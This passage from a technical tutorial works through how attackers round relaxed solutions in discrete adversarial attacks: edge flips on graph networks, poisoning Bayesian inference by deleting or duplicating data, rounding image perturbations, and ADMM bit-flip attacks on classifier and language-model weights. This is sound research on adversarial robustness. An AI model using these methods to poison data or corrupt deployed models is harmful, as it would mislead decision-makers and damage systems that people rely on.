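It is not enough for a relaxation to agree with the original function at 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues show this on the problem of finding the largest group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. With a loss that is linear in each entry, their method finds groups that average 92.6% of the largest possible size on a set of Twitter graphs. When they replace each entry $s_i$ with $\sin(9\pi s_i/2)$, which still equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 but oscillates in between, the average falls to 76.8%.

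### Graph networks with fractional edges

A graph convolutional network meets the requirement of agreement at discrete points, since edge weights of 0 and 1 give its ordinary prediction. But its margin is generally not concave in each edge weight. ReLUs are convex, so a hidden unit that raises the margin bends it upward, as in the example with the single feature $x$.

Removing the ReLUs would not solve the problem, because the network uses the same edges in every layer. Suppose two nodes have features 1 and −½, with a possible edge of weight $s$ between them. In each of two linear layers, every node adds $s$ times its neighbour's value to its own. After the first layer, their values are $1 - s/2$ and $s - ½$. After the second, the first node's value is $1 - s + s^2$. If the network subtracts 0.9 from this to get the margin, the margin is 0.1 both with and without the edge, but −0.15 with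 half an edge, so only the fractional attack succeeds. If $s$ were instead the probability that the edge is present, the expected margin would have $s$ in place of $s^2$, because a variable that is either 0 or 1 equals its own square, and the margin would stay at 0.1.

Averaging over neighbours causes a different distortion. Suppose a target node has the value 1, a possible neighbour has the value −1, and the margin is their weighted average, $(1-s)/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the weight of the edge between them. Half an edge ($s = ½$) lowers the margin from 1 to ⅓, which is two thirds of the effect of a whole edge. With two such targets and a budget of one edge, the best relaxed attack adds half an edge to each and lowers the total margin from 2 to ⅔, while the best discrete attack lowers it only to 1.

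Xu and colleagues' attack also lacks the penalty. It enforces the budget by projection, so no term in the loss stops entry-by-entry rounding from adding every edge that lowers the margin. An attacker could add a suitable penalty, but it would not make the network's margin concave.

Wang and colleagues measured what can happen without the concavity condition. They used ordinary graph networks to predict a solution's objective value and fed them fractional choices, though in tasks that are not attacks. In one task, which assigns imprecise components to a circuit, rounding raised the average loss from 4.41 to 9.31. In another, which selects edges so that every node touches at least one, it raised the loss from 62.58 to 70.20. With networks designed to be linear in each entry, rounding lowered the loss in both tasks, from 6.67 to 5.19 and from 46.37 to 45.73. Rounding also lowered the ordinary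 networks' loss in two other tasks.

An attacker could train a substitute network with the required form, but the guarantee would then apply to the substitute's loss, not the target's. The restriction can also make the substitute less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that, for predicting a circuit's hardware use, a network linear in each entry, with interactions only between neighbouring nodes, fitted the data much worse than an unrestricted one.

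## How much is lost in rounding?

The attacker can turn the relaxed solution of the three-flip example into a real attack by dropping the fifth of A and keeping B and C. This lowers the value from 13.6 to 12, a rounding loss of 1.6. The best discrete attack, A with C, has a value of 13, which is 1 more than the rounded attack. The other 0.6 of the loss is the integrality gap, which no rounding rule can recover.

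A gradient search adds another error, because it can stop before it reaches the relaxed optimum. Write $F_S$ for the value of the best discrete attack, $F_T$ for the relaxed optimum, $\tilde s$ for the fractional point where the search stops and $\hat s$ for the discrete attack after rounding. Then

$$F_S - F(\hat s) \;=\; \big[F_T - F(\tilde s)\big] \;+\; \big[F(\tilde s) - F(\hat s)\big] \;-\; \big[F_T - F_S\big].$$

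The first bracket is the search error, the second is the rounding loss, and the third is the integrality gap. The gap has a minus sign because it is the part of the relaxed value that no discrete attack can achieve.

A worse fractional solution can lead to a better attack. The point $(0.9,\, 0.1,\, 1)$ has value 12.9, so its search error is 0.7. It rounds to A with C, which has value 13, so the rounding loss is −0.1 and the shortfall is $0.7 - 0.1 - 0.6 = 0$.

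The attacker can measure the rounding loss by evaluating $F$ before and after rounding. For a neural network, the search error and the integrality gap are usually unknown, because nobody knows the relaxed optimum or the binary optimum.

When the effects of flips are additive and there is a single budget, the relaxed problem has an optimal solution with at most one fractional flip. Rounding that flip down to zero loses less than its full value, which hardly matters if the attack makes thousands of small flips. When flips interact, a gradient search can spread the budget over thousands of fractional entries. The result then depends on the rounding rule, unless the objective meets a condition like the one Wang and colleagues give for rounding without loss.

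### Four rounding rules

The simplest rounding rule, thresholding, makes every flip whose entry is above one half. It ignores the budget, so it can far exceed it or use none of it. Suppose the budget allows three flips. Five entries of 0.6 add up to 3, but thresholding makes all five flips. A hundred entries of 0.03 also add up to 3, and thresholding makes none.

An attacker can instead go through the entries from largest to smallest and make every flip that fits the remaining budget. This uses the whole budget in both cases, though the choice among tied entries is arbitrary.

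Another rule moves to the nearest discrete attack within the budget. If all flips use the same amount of the budget, this is thresholding with a cap. The rule makes the flips with entries above one half, keeping only the largest if there are too many. It still makes no flips when there are a hundred entries of 0.03.

The last rule treats the entries as probabilities. The attacker draws each flip at random, discards any draw that exceeds the budget, and keeps the best of the rest.

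The table shows these rules applied to two points from the three-flip example: the relaxed optimum, and the point that the projected gradient search reached after one step, which has a value of 13.32.

| Rule | From $(0.2,\, 1,\, 1)$ | From $(0.74,\, 0.712,\, 0.484)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at one half | B, C: value 12 | A, B: over budget |
| Largest entries that fit | B, C: value 12 | A, C: value 13 |
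| Nearest allowed attack | B, C: value 12 | A: value 8 |
| Best of 20 random draws | B, C: value 12 | A, C: value 13, in 89% of cases |

At the relaxed optimum, a random draw gives B with C 80% of the time. The other 20% of draws add A and exceed the budget. None of the rules finds A with C, even with more draws, because the relaxed optimum already includes B as a whole flip and none of the rules removes a whole flip that fits the budget.

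At the earlier point, all three entries are still uncertain. A single draw gives A with C about 10% of the time, so 20 draws have an 89% chance of finding that pair. The allowed attack nearest the fractional point is A alone, which leaves 3 units of the budget unused. Distance is a poor guide here because it doesn't reflect the value of each flip.

### How often a random draw exceeds the budget

Suppose every flip uses one unit of a whole-number budget $b$, and the entries add up to $b$. The number of flips in a random draw then has mean and median $b$, so a draw exceeds the budget at most half the time. With a budget of 3, this happens in 34% of draws for five entries of 0.6 and in 35% for a hundred entries of 0.03.

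With larger budgets, the share of draws that exceed the budget can come close to one half. If a search on Cora spreads the budget of 264 flips over many small entries, the number of flips in a draw has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{264} \approx 16$, and about 48% of draws exceed the budget. The standard deviation is smaller if most entries are close to 0 or 1.

Xu and colleagues take 20 draws and, among those within the budget, keep the one that causes the most misclassifications. If at least half of all draws are within the budget, the chance that all 20 exceed it is below one in a million. Repeated draws also make a strong attack more likely. If one draw in 20 is both within the budget and unusually strong, 20 draws have a 64% chance of including at least one. The attacker can also compare draws directly by their misclassification rate, even though that rate has no useful gradient.

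Geisler and colleagues use random draws on graphs with millions of nodes. Their projection keeps the expected number of flips within the budget during the search, and the final draw must satisfy it exactly.

Discarding the draws that exceed the budget tends to lower the attack value. The average of a linear attack value over all draws equals its value at the fractional point, but the draws within the budget tend to have fewer flips. In the Cora case with many small entries, these draws leave about 13 flips unused on average.

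### Fractional observations in Bayesian inference

The attacks by Carreau and colleagues on Bayesian inference, which delete or repeat data points by changing their weights, show the three errors in more detail. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution $\pi(\theta)$ over unknown parameters and uses data to turn it into a posterior distribution. Each observation $X_i$ contributes a factor $\pi(X_i \mid \theta)$, the probability of that observation if the parameters are $\theta$. With a weight $w_i$ for each observation, the posterior is

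$$\pi_w(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}.$$

Giving an observation a weight of ½ replaces its factor with the square root of that factor. The formula still gives a distribution to sample from, even though no dataset contains half an observation, so the attacker can relax the weights to fractional values. The budget is $\sum_i |w_i - 1| \le B$, and each weight must lie between 0 and a limit $L$.

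For a simple case, suppose the posterior mean is the weighted average of the data, and the data are 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3. An attacker who wants it to be 2, and can only reduce the weight of the last observation, solves

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 6w}{2 + w} = 2$$

and gets $w = 0.25$. The relaxed attack hits the target exactly. Rounding the weight to 0 deletes the observation and moves the average to 1.5, past the target.

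Carreau and colleagues minimise $J(w)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the target distribution $\pi_A$.

 Its derivative with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\big[\log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}\big[\log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

The search therefore lowers the weight of observations that fit the current posterior better than the target, and raises the weight of those that fit the target better. The attacker can estimate both averages from samples. The second derivatives of $J$ form a covariance matrix, so $J$ is convex. Under suitable conditions, projected gradient steps converge to the relaxed optimum. The search error then shrinks towards 0, so the shortfall comes from rounding.

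This attack requires a complete target distribution. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, let the attacker target only selected features of the posterior, such as the mean of one coefficient. For a single feature $h(\theta)$ with target $m$, they minimise

$$J(w) = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h(\theta)] - m\big)^2.$$

$J$ is generally not convex. The convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small allowed change lowers $J$ to first order. If the number of samples per step is fixed, it guarantees only an approximate stationary point.

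One of their experiments shows how large the search error can be. The attacker tries to raise the posterior variance of a regression coefficient from 0.014 to 0.5 without moving its mean. One version of the objective sets a target for the average of the squared coefficient, and the other for the average squared distance from the original mean. Both versions equal zero under exactly the same conditions. With the first version, however, the search can remove most of the objective by shifting the mean, and then it stalls. The variance never rises above its original value at any budget, and no rounding rule could have changed that. With the second version, the variance reaches 0.22 to 0.28 on a budget of 100 changes to 200 observations.

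### Rounding to whole observations

Both papers round to the nearest allowed integer weights. Let $\Delta_i = |w_i - 1|$ be the deviation of weight $i$ from 1. The rule keeps the whole part of every deviation, which leaves a budget of $N = B - \sum_i \lfloor \Delta_i \rfloor$. It then rounds up to $N$ of the fractional parts above ½ to 1, largest first, and sets the rest to 0. Each change keeps its direction, so a partial deletion becomes either a full deletion or no change.

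For example, deviations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 3, the whole budget. All four are above ½, but only the first three can be rounded up to 1 within the budget, so the rule drops the 0.6.

To see why this gives the nearest point, let $\varepsilon$ be a fractional part. Rounding it down adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the squared distance and rounding it up adds $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The difference is

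$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon,$$

so rounding up brings the point closer only if $\varepsilon$ is above ½, and it helps most for the largest fractions. In the example, the squared distance is $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.5$. The limits on individual weights need no separate check, because rounding a number between 0 and $L$ to a neighbouring integer keeps it in that range.

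### A bound from gradient and curvature

Naveiro and colleagues bound the damage from rounding with two quantities, the gradient at the fractional point and the curvature of $J$. Let $\xi$ be a number such that the gradient changes by at most $\xi$ times the distance between any two points of the relaxed set. Let $w$ be the fractional solution, $\hat w$ the rounded one and $v = \hat w - w$ the move between them. The relaxed set is convex, so the straight line from $w$ to $\hat w$ stays inside it, and adding up the slope along that line gives

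$$J(\hat w) - J(w) = \int_0^1 \nabla J(w + tv)^\top v \, dt \;\le\; \nabla J(w)^\top v + \int_0^1 \xi\, t\, \|v\|^2 \, dt = \nabla J(w)^\top v + \frac{\xi}{2}\|v\|^2.$$

The gradient term is how much would be lost in rounding if $J$ were linear in the direction of the move. The curvature term allows for the slope getting worse along the way.

At a stationary point of the relaxed problem, all the fractional weights must have the same marginal effect per unit of budget, or the search could still gain by shifting budget between them. This common rate is the multiplier $\lambda$. If the relaxed solution uses the whole budget, the gradient term equals $\lambda$ times the budget that rounding leaves unused. With deviations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, rounding still uses all 3 units of the budget, so the gradient term is 0 and the bound is $0.25\,\xi$. With a hundred deviations of 0.03, rounding removes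 every change, and the bound is $3\lambda + 0.045\,\xi$.

For the average of 1, 2 and 6, the objective is the squared distance from 2. The relaxed solution brings the objective to 0, and the gradient there is also 0. The largest curvature is 12.375, at $w = 0$, and rounding moves the weight by 0.25, so the objective can increase by at most $\frac{1}{2} \times 12.375 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.39$. It actually increases by $(1.5 - 2)^2 = 0.25$.

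If $J$ is convex and the search has found its relaxed minimum $w^c$, the bound also limits the distance from the best integer attack $w^*$. As in any relaxation, the three values are ordered:

$$J(w^c) \le J(w^*) \le J(\hat w).$$

The rounded attack is therefore at least as close in value to $w^*$ as to $w^c$. The same argument applies to the convex distance that Carreau and colleagues use, provided its curvature is bounded. Without convexity, the bound limits only the attacker's loss relative to the point where the search stopped. The attacker seldom knows $\xi$, so the bound is more useful for explaining which solutions round well than for calculating the loss in advance.

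### Rounded relaxation against integer steps

An attacker can avoid rounding by changing one whole observation at a time. In this method, which I will call integer steps, the attacker estimates the gradient, deletes or copies the single most promising observation, and then estimates the gradient again.

One-shot ranking, which needs less computation, estimates the gradient once on the clean data and uses the whole budget on the observations with the largest gradient entries.

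Carreau and colleagues compare the three approaches on a simulated regression with 100 observations, where the attacker tries to move the slope from about 0.3 to 0 and keep the rest of the posterior unchanged. Up to a budget of 40, the best version of rounded relaxation does about as well as the best version of integer steps. Beyond 40, the distance to the target starts to rise again for rounded relaxation but not for that version of integer steps. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack worse, since the attacker can leave some of it unused. Measurements before and after rounding suggest that rounding causes this rise, because as the budget grows, fewer of the relaxed weights are already whole numbers and the rounding loss increases. An attacker can limit the loss by also running the method with smaller budgets and using the best attack found.

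Naveiro and colleagues run a similar comparison with 200 observations and two correlated predictors. The attacker wants to move the posterior mean of one coefficient from about 2 to 0, using up to 100 deletions and copies, with at most two copies of any observation. Rounded relaxation and integer steps reach similar objective values, and both bring the mean almost to 0 at the largest budget. Results from integer steps vary more between runs when the budget is large. One-shot ranking levels off much further from the target because its ranking goes out of date as the posterior moves.

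In this experiment the correlation between the predictors is 0.8, and rounding does little harm. When Naveiro and colleagues raise the correlation to 0.95, the attack overshoots at large budgets. The relaxed solution reaches the target, but rounding moves the posterior past it, as in the example with 1, 2 and 6.

Rounded relaxation can still be the stronger method. In a study of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, frequent flooding appears to be associated with higher zinc levels. The attacker can only delete samples and wants to bring the estimated effect from 0.42 to 0. Rounded relaxation comes close to this target with 20 deletions, while integer steps need 30 and one-shot ranking does not come close even with 40. In one of the best runs with 20 deletions, the estimate falls to 0.05, with a 95% credible interval from −0.21 to 0.30. When more deletions are allowed, rounding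 can again push the estimate past 0.

An integer-step attack has no rounding loss, but it can make an early deletion that later proves to be a poor choice. It also needs a new gradient estimate for every change, and each estimate may require a long sampling run. Carreau and colleagues found that the faster versions of rounded relaxation converged in a few iterations, while integer steps took longer. Integer steps still scale to large datasets. In a microcredit study of 16,560 businesses, 20 changes moved the estimated effect on profits from −4.71 to 6.28, with a credible interval just above zero.

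Rounding matters less when the attacker only needs to cross a threshold. Naveiro and colleagues attack a model of radon levels in 919 homes, which a regulator uses to decide whether a new home needs treatment costing 2,000. The expected health cost without treatment is 2,188, so the regulator orders treatment. The attacker aims to lower the health cost to 1,950, which leaves a safety margin of 50. Deleting seven homes in other counties from the data lowers it to 1,976, which misses the target but still reverses the decision.

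### Rounding pixels

Attacks on images usually treat pixels as continuous, but an 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer vision conferences. In 88% of them, the attack produced continuous values instead of a valid digital image.

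The original values are whole numbers, so rounding the attacked image is the same as rounding the perturbation. Any change smaller than half a level disappears. The clearest example is the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that moves every value up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.4, rounding restores the original image exactly. If $\epsilon$ is 0.6, every change becomes a full level, which makes the perturbation two thirds larger.

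Perturbations that vary from pixel to pixel lose strength more gradually. If the changes point in a random direction and have a root mean square size of 0.2 levels, they roughly follow a normal distribution, and only about 1.2% of them exceed half a level. Rounding removes the rest. On average, rounding shrinks the perturbation when its root mean square size is below about 0.28 levels. Strong attacks on ordinary image classifiers often need changes no larger than this.

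Rounding can also undo larger perturbations. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can move the image back across it. In one example, a network trained to resist attacks still recognised a school bus after rounding, even though the typical change was about 12 levels.

### Choosing the rounding direction

Bonnet and colleagues let each value be rounded up or down to a neighbouring whole number. With $n$ values there are up to $2^n$ possible images, so choosing the directions is a combinatorial attack. Always rounding towards the original image gives the least distortion but erases every change smaller than one level. Always following the gradient has the strongest effect on the classifier, to first order, but often changes the image more than necessary.

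Their method combines the two aims. Let $u_j$ be the attack's continuous change to value $j$, and $e_j$ the whole-number change after rounding. Let $g_j$ be the derivative, with respect to value $j$, of the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the class the attack is aiming for. The attacker wants this difference below zero. For a penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the method minimises

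$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(e_j^2 + \lambda\, g_j\, e_j\big), \qquad e_j \in \{\lfloor u_j \rfloor,\, \lceil u_j \rceil\}.$$

This is Lagrangian relaxation applied to the problem of finding the successful attack with the least distortion, using a linear approximation of the classifier. The sum has separate terms for each value, so the values can be rounded independently. If $k = \lfloor u_j \rfloor$, rounding up instead of down adds $(k+1)^2 - k^2 = 2k + 1$ to the squared distortion and $\lambda g_j$ to the linearized classifier term. Rounding up is therefore better when $\lambda g_j < -(2k+1)$.

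For a continuous change of 0.3 with $g_j = -0.02$, rounding up adds 1 more to the squared distortion than rounding down does, so the method rounds down until $\lambda$ reaches 50 and up after that. For a change of 1.3 with the same derivative, the difference is 3, so the switch comes at $\lambda = 150$. About a quarter of the values never switch, because the same rounding direction is better for both aims.

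Bonnet and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by sorting the switching points and binary searching for the smallest one at which the network misclassifies the image. The linear approximation is often poor for ordinary networks, so they use it only to rank the values, and they test each candidate on the real network. For images with about 268,000 values, the search takes at most 18 runs of the network.

The tests use 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Against the classifier ResNet-18, ordinary rounding ruins all four attacks tested. With the chosen rounding directions, the fast gradient sign method does at least as well as with continuous values, and the other three lose only a little. The differences between the attacks also become very small, so part of the advantage that stronger attacks show on continuous images disappears after rounding.

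Rounding during the search can work better still. The DDN attack raises its distortion limit after each step that fails to fool the classifier and lowers it after each step that succeeds. Its original version rounds to the nearest whole number at every step, which disturbs the planned distortion. Bonnet and colleagues instead choose $\lambda$ at each step so that the rounded image has approximately the planned distortion. This version outperforms both the original and a continuous search that applies their rounding method only at the end, since later steps can correct for the effects of earlier rounding.

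## Can the search be driven to 0 and 1 before rounding?

When an attacker rounds only at the end, the search can no longer correct the errors that rounding introduces. If the search ends at or near a discrete attack, rounding changes little. The simplest way to encourage this is to penalize fractional values.

### Charging for fractional flips

The product $s(1-s)$ is 0 when $s$ is 0 or 1 and largest, at ¼, when $s$ is one half. The attacker can subtract it for every flip, with a penalty weight $\beta$:

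$$\max_{s}\; F(s) - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i).$$

Only fractional attacks lose value. In the three-flip example, the relaxed optimum $(0.2,\, 1,\, 1)$ now has value $13.6 - 0.16\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds 3.75, this drops below 13, the value of A with C, which becomes the best point in the relaxed set.

A gradient search may still miss it, because the penalty creates local maxima. Suppose $\beta$ is 4 and the search is at $(0.2,\, 1,\, 1)$. Raising A means giving up part of B or C, which immediately lowers the objective, and lowering A reduces the value by more than it reduces the penalty, so the search stays there. If $\beta$ is above 13.3, the search lowers A to 0 and ends with B and C, whose total value is only 12.

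At $(0.8,\, 1,\, 0)$, no penalty weight removes the fraction. Raising A to 1 would reduce the penalty, but the budget is used up, and lowering B to free some of it would make B fractional too. For any $\beta$ above about 0.15, this point is a local maximum.

Attackers can start with a small $\beta$ and raise it in stages, so that the penalty barely affects the early search. But Wu and Ghanem (2016) note in *ℓp-Box ADMM* that, in such schemes generally, each stage is a non-convex problem that takes time to solve, and the result depends more on the starting point as the penalty weight grows.

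### Where a box meets a sphere

Wu and Ghanem instead impose the 0/1 requirement as two continuous constraints. The first is the usual box, $0 \le s_i \le 1$. The other is a sphere centred at one half in every coordinate:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s_i - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{n}{4}.$$

With two flips, the box is a square and the sphere is a circle of radius $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$ around $(½,\, ½)$. On the left side of the square, where $s_1 = 0$, the equation becomes $(s_2 - ½)^2 = ¼$, so $s_2$ is 0 or 1. The other sides work the same way. The circle passes through the four corners and lies outside the square everywhere else.

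For $n$ flips, each entry in the box is at most ½ from the centre, so each squared term is at most ¼. The terms can add up to $n/4$ only if every entry is 0 or 1. The same proof works with any positive power $p$ in place of the square if $n/2^p$ replaces $n/4$, which explains the name "ℓp-box".

Expanding the squares shows how this relates to the penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s_i - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{n}{4} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i).$$

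A point is therefore on the sphere exactly when its penalty terms add up to 0. The difference is in how the search enforces this condition.

### Splitting the constraints

Finding the nearest point of the box is easy, and so is finding the nearest point of the sphere, but maximising $F$ over the points that lie on both is the original discrete problem. Wu and Ghanem use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each constraint its own copy of the variables. The copy $v$ has to lie in the box, the copy $w$ has to lie on the sphere, and the attack $s$ has to equal both. They minimise a cost; for an attacker who maximises $F$, the augmented Lagrangian is

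$$F(s) - y^\top(s - v) - z^\top(s - w) - \frac{\rho}{2}\|s - v\|^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}\|s - w\|^2.$$

The vectors $y$ and $z$ are the multipliers for the two equalities. The squared terms, with penalty weight $\rho$, make the Lagrangian "augmented". They keep the copies close to each other while the multipliers are still wrong.

Each iteration first improves $s$ with the copies fixed, while keeping to the budget. It then updates the copies by projection:

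$$v = \text{nearest point of the box to } s + y/\rho, \qquad w = \text{nearest point of the sphere to } s + z/\rho.$$

The box projection clips every entry to between 0 and 1. The sphere projection stretches or shrinks the line from the centre. For a point $a$, it gives

$$\tfrac12 + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\cdot\frac{a - \tfrac12}{\|a - \tfrac12\|}.$$

Finally, the multipliers change in proportion to the remaining disagreement, with a step factor $\gamma$:

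$$y \leftarrow y + \gamma\rho\,(s - v), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \gamma\rho\,(s - w).$$

Suppose $s = (0.9,\, 0.4)$ and both multipliers are 0. The point is already in the box, so $v = (0.9,\, 0.4)$. The sphere projection gives $w \approx (1.19,\, 0.33)$, which lowers the second entry and raises the first above 1, outside the box. If the first entry settles at 1, the second must be 0 or 1 for the point to lie on the circle.

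### What convergence guarantees

The standard convergence theory for ADMM assumes convex sets, and a sphere is not convex because the point halfway between two points on it lies inside it. Wu and Ghanem prove a weaker result for quadratic objectives with linear constraints. If the penalty weights approach finite values, and the multipliers stay bounded and eventually stop changing, then the variables converge to 0/1 values that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. The assumption about the multipliers held in all their experiments, but they cannot guarantee it in general.

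Even when it holds, the KKT conditions do not separate good attacks from bad ones. At a 0/1 point, they require numbers $\mu_i \ge 0$ for the sides of the box and one number $\nu$ of either sign for the sphere, such that

$$(2s_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i} = \mu_i + \nu \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Suitable values of $\nu$ and $\mu_i$ always exist, because choosing $\nu$ below all the left-hand sides makes every $\mu_i$ positive. Every discrete attack within the budget satisfies the conditions, including the attack that flips nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the attack is valid, and its strength can only be determined by experiment.

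Wu and Ghanem's results are encouraging on this point, though none of their tasks is an attack. One task separates an image into foreground and background by minimising an energy function. With two classes, an exact algorithm finds the minimum, so we can measure how far every other method falls short of it.

| Pixels | True minimum | ℓp-box ADMM | Binary relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −3,229 | −3,204 | −2,891 |
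| 500,000 | −178,820 | −178,029 | −172,446 |

ADMM comes within 1% of the minimum in both cases, while binary relaxation is off by about 10% on the smaller image and 4% on the larger one. ADMM is also faster than a method that adds a penalty with rising weights. On a 5,000-pixel image, ADMM reaches the true minimum of −1,371 in a quarter of a second, while the penalty method takes 16 minutes to reach −1,325.

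In clustering, the relaxed problem has a trivial solution in which every data point belongs to each of the $K$ clusters with weight $1/K$. The equal weights give no basis for rounding a point to one cluster rather than another. The sphere constraint excludes this solution, and on all four datasets ADMM matched or beat the objective values of the other methods tested.

### Selecting weight bits

Bai and colleagues use the method for their attack on the stored bits of an image classifier. They minimise

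$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2(s) \quad \text{subject to at most } k \text{ flips}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_1$ pushes one image into a chosen wrong class. It reaches 0 when that class's score is high enough and the correct class's score is low enough, each by a fixed margin. The term $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the cross-entropy loss on other images with their correct labels. The attack can change only the last-layer weights that feed the first image's correct class and the chosen wrong class. In ResNet-18, 512 numbers enter the last layer, so with 8-bit weights the problem has $2 \times 512 \times 8 = 8{,}192$ binary variables.

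For 0/1 vectors, the number of flips equals the squared distance from the original bits, which is also defined for fractional values. Bai and colleagues turn the limit on flips into an equation by adding a nonnegative variable for the unused flips, and give this equation its own multiplier and penalty weight. The box and sphere copies work as before.

The network's loss has no formula for the best $s$, so each iteration approximates it with five gradient steps. Bai and colleagues therefore can't guarantee convergence at all. In the two runs they plot, the distances between $s$ and its copies first grow and then shrink towards 0. The objective falls at first and rises slightly towards the end, as the constraints force the bits to 0 and 1. This rise happens while the search can still adjust the other bits.

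The runs stop when the squared distance to each copy is at most $10^{-4}$, but a point can pass this test with up to three bits at one half. The sphere's radius is about 45.25 for 8,192 variables, and setting one bit to exactly one half moves the point only about 0.003 off the sphere. Three bits is a lot for an attack that flips about seven, so a final check on whole bits is still necessary.

On ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, the ADMM attack succeeds in all 1,000 attempts on ImageNet images, with an average of 7.37 bit flips. Accuracy on other images drops from 69.50% to 69.41%. An adapted gradient descent attack also succeeds every time but needs 18.54 flips, and a heuristic bit search succeeds on 79.3% of the images with 24.57 flips. The ADMM attack takes longer, at 223 seconds per image against 62 for gradient descent and 19 for the heuristic search. The competing attacks were designed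 for somewhat different goals, and Bai and colleagues do not test ordinary binary relaxation followed by rounding, so it is unknown how much of the advantage comes from the sphere.

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to find weight bits whose flips make a language model's answers as long as possible. Its relaxed solutions often change far more bits than the budget allows. A converged solution would respect that limit, so the search evidently stops before the constraints hold.

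Yan and colleagues therefore add a discrete step, which makes the method a greedy search guided by ADMM. They rank the bits by how far the relaxed solution moved them and by their place value in the stored number, and discard those whose flip would go against the gradient. They test the top candidates one at a time on the real model and keep the best flip. Then they lower the flip limit by one and solve the relaxed problem again.

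The method needs 1 to 4 flips on the ten models tested. A simpler method that follows the largest gradients needs 3 to 26 on the nine models where Yan and colleagues compare the two. Unlike the first method, the simpler one does not test candidates on the model, which may explain part of the difference.

### Sigmoids and falling temperatures

An attacker can also define the variables in a way that pushes them towards 0 and 1. The plain sigmoid variables of *Attack by Unlearning* do not do this, so the edge weights can still be far from 0 and 1 when the search ends. The attack then keeps the largest weights at each node it has added to the graph, up to that node's budget, and sets the rest to 0.

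Dividing the unrestricted number $\theta_i$ behind each weight by a temperature $\tau$ changes that:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_i/\tau}}.$$

For $\theta_i = 0.5$, the weight is 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, the curve approaches a step from 0 to 1 at $\theta_i = 0$. Lowering the Gumbel-softmax temperature similarly pushes the weights in a choice among words towards 0 and 1.

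Starting with a low temperature would stall the search. The slope of $s_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $s_i(1-s_i)/\tau$. At $\theta_i = 0.5$, it drops from 0.235 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.0009 at $\tau = 0.05$, where the attack value has almost no influence on $\theta_i$. Lowering the temperature gradually lets the search explore while the slopes are large, then pushes the $s_i$ toward 0 and 1.

The temperature has to fall slowly enough for gradient steps to adjust $\theta$ along the way. If $\theta$ no longer changes, lowering the temperature to 0 is the same as thresholding at one half, with the same faults. For example, a hundred entries of 0.03 add up to a budget of 3. Halving the temperature shrinks each entry to about 0.001 and the total to about 0.1. Unless further gradient steps raise some of the entries, continued cooling drives them all to 0 and leaves the budget unused.

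### Evaluating whole flips and updating hidden values

All these searches still run the model on fractional inputs most of the time. Rounding after every step would avoid that, but *Attack by Unlearning* points out that it can erase progress. If each step raises an edge value from 0 to 0.2 and rounding returns it to 0, the edge is never added.

The remedy is to keep two sets of variables. A hidden value $s_i$ between 0 and 1 stores the progress, and the model receives the whole flip

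$$u_i = 1 \text{ if } s_i \ge \tfrac12, \qquad u_i = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Three updates of 0.2 now bring the hidden value to 0.6, and the third causes the flip. Every evaluation of $F$ uses an actual discrete attack.

The step from $s_i$ to $u_i$ is flat except for its jump at one half, so its derivative is 0 everywhere else and the chain rule gives no direction for updating $s_i$. The usual solution is to treat the derivative of the step as 1 and update $s_i$ with $\partial F/\partial u_i$. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient, and it is common in training networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

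A straight-through gradient measures the effect of a small change to $u_i$ at 0 or 1, but the search uses it to decide whether to flip $u_i$ completely. In the earlier example, the target node's margin is $(1-u)/(1+u)$ when the attacker adds an edge of weight $u$, so adding or removing the whole edge changes the margin by 1. The slope at $u = 0$ gives an estimated drop of 2 for adding the edge, and the slope at $u = 1$ gives an estimated rise of only ½ for removing it.

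The error does not average out over random draws, which is what makes the gradient biased. Suppose a single flip has the attack value $F(u) = au + cu^2$, and the attacker makes it with probability $s$. The expected value is $(a + c)s$, so its true slope is $a + c$. The straight-through slope is $a$ when the draw gives 0 and $a + 2c$ when it gives 1, with an average of

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,(a + 2c) = a + 2cs.$$

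The bias is $c(2s - 1)$. It disappears only if $F$ has no curvature in $u$ or if $s$ is exactly one half.

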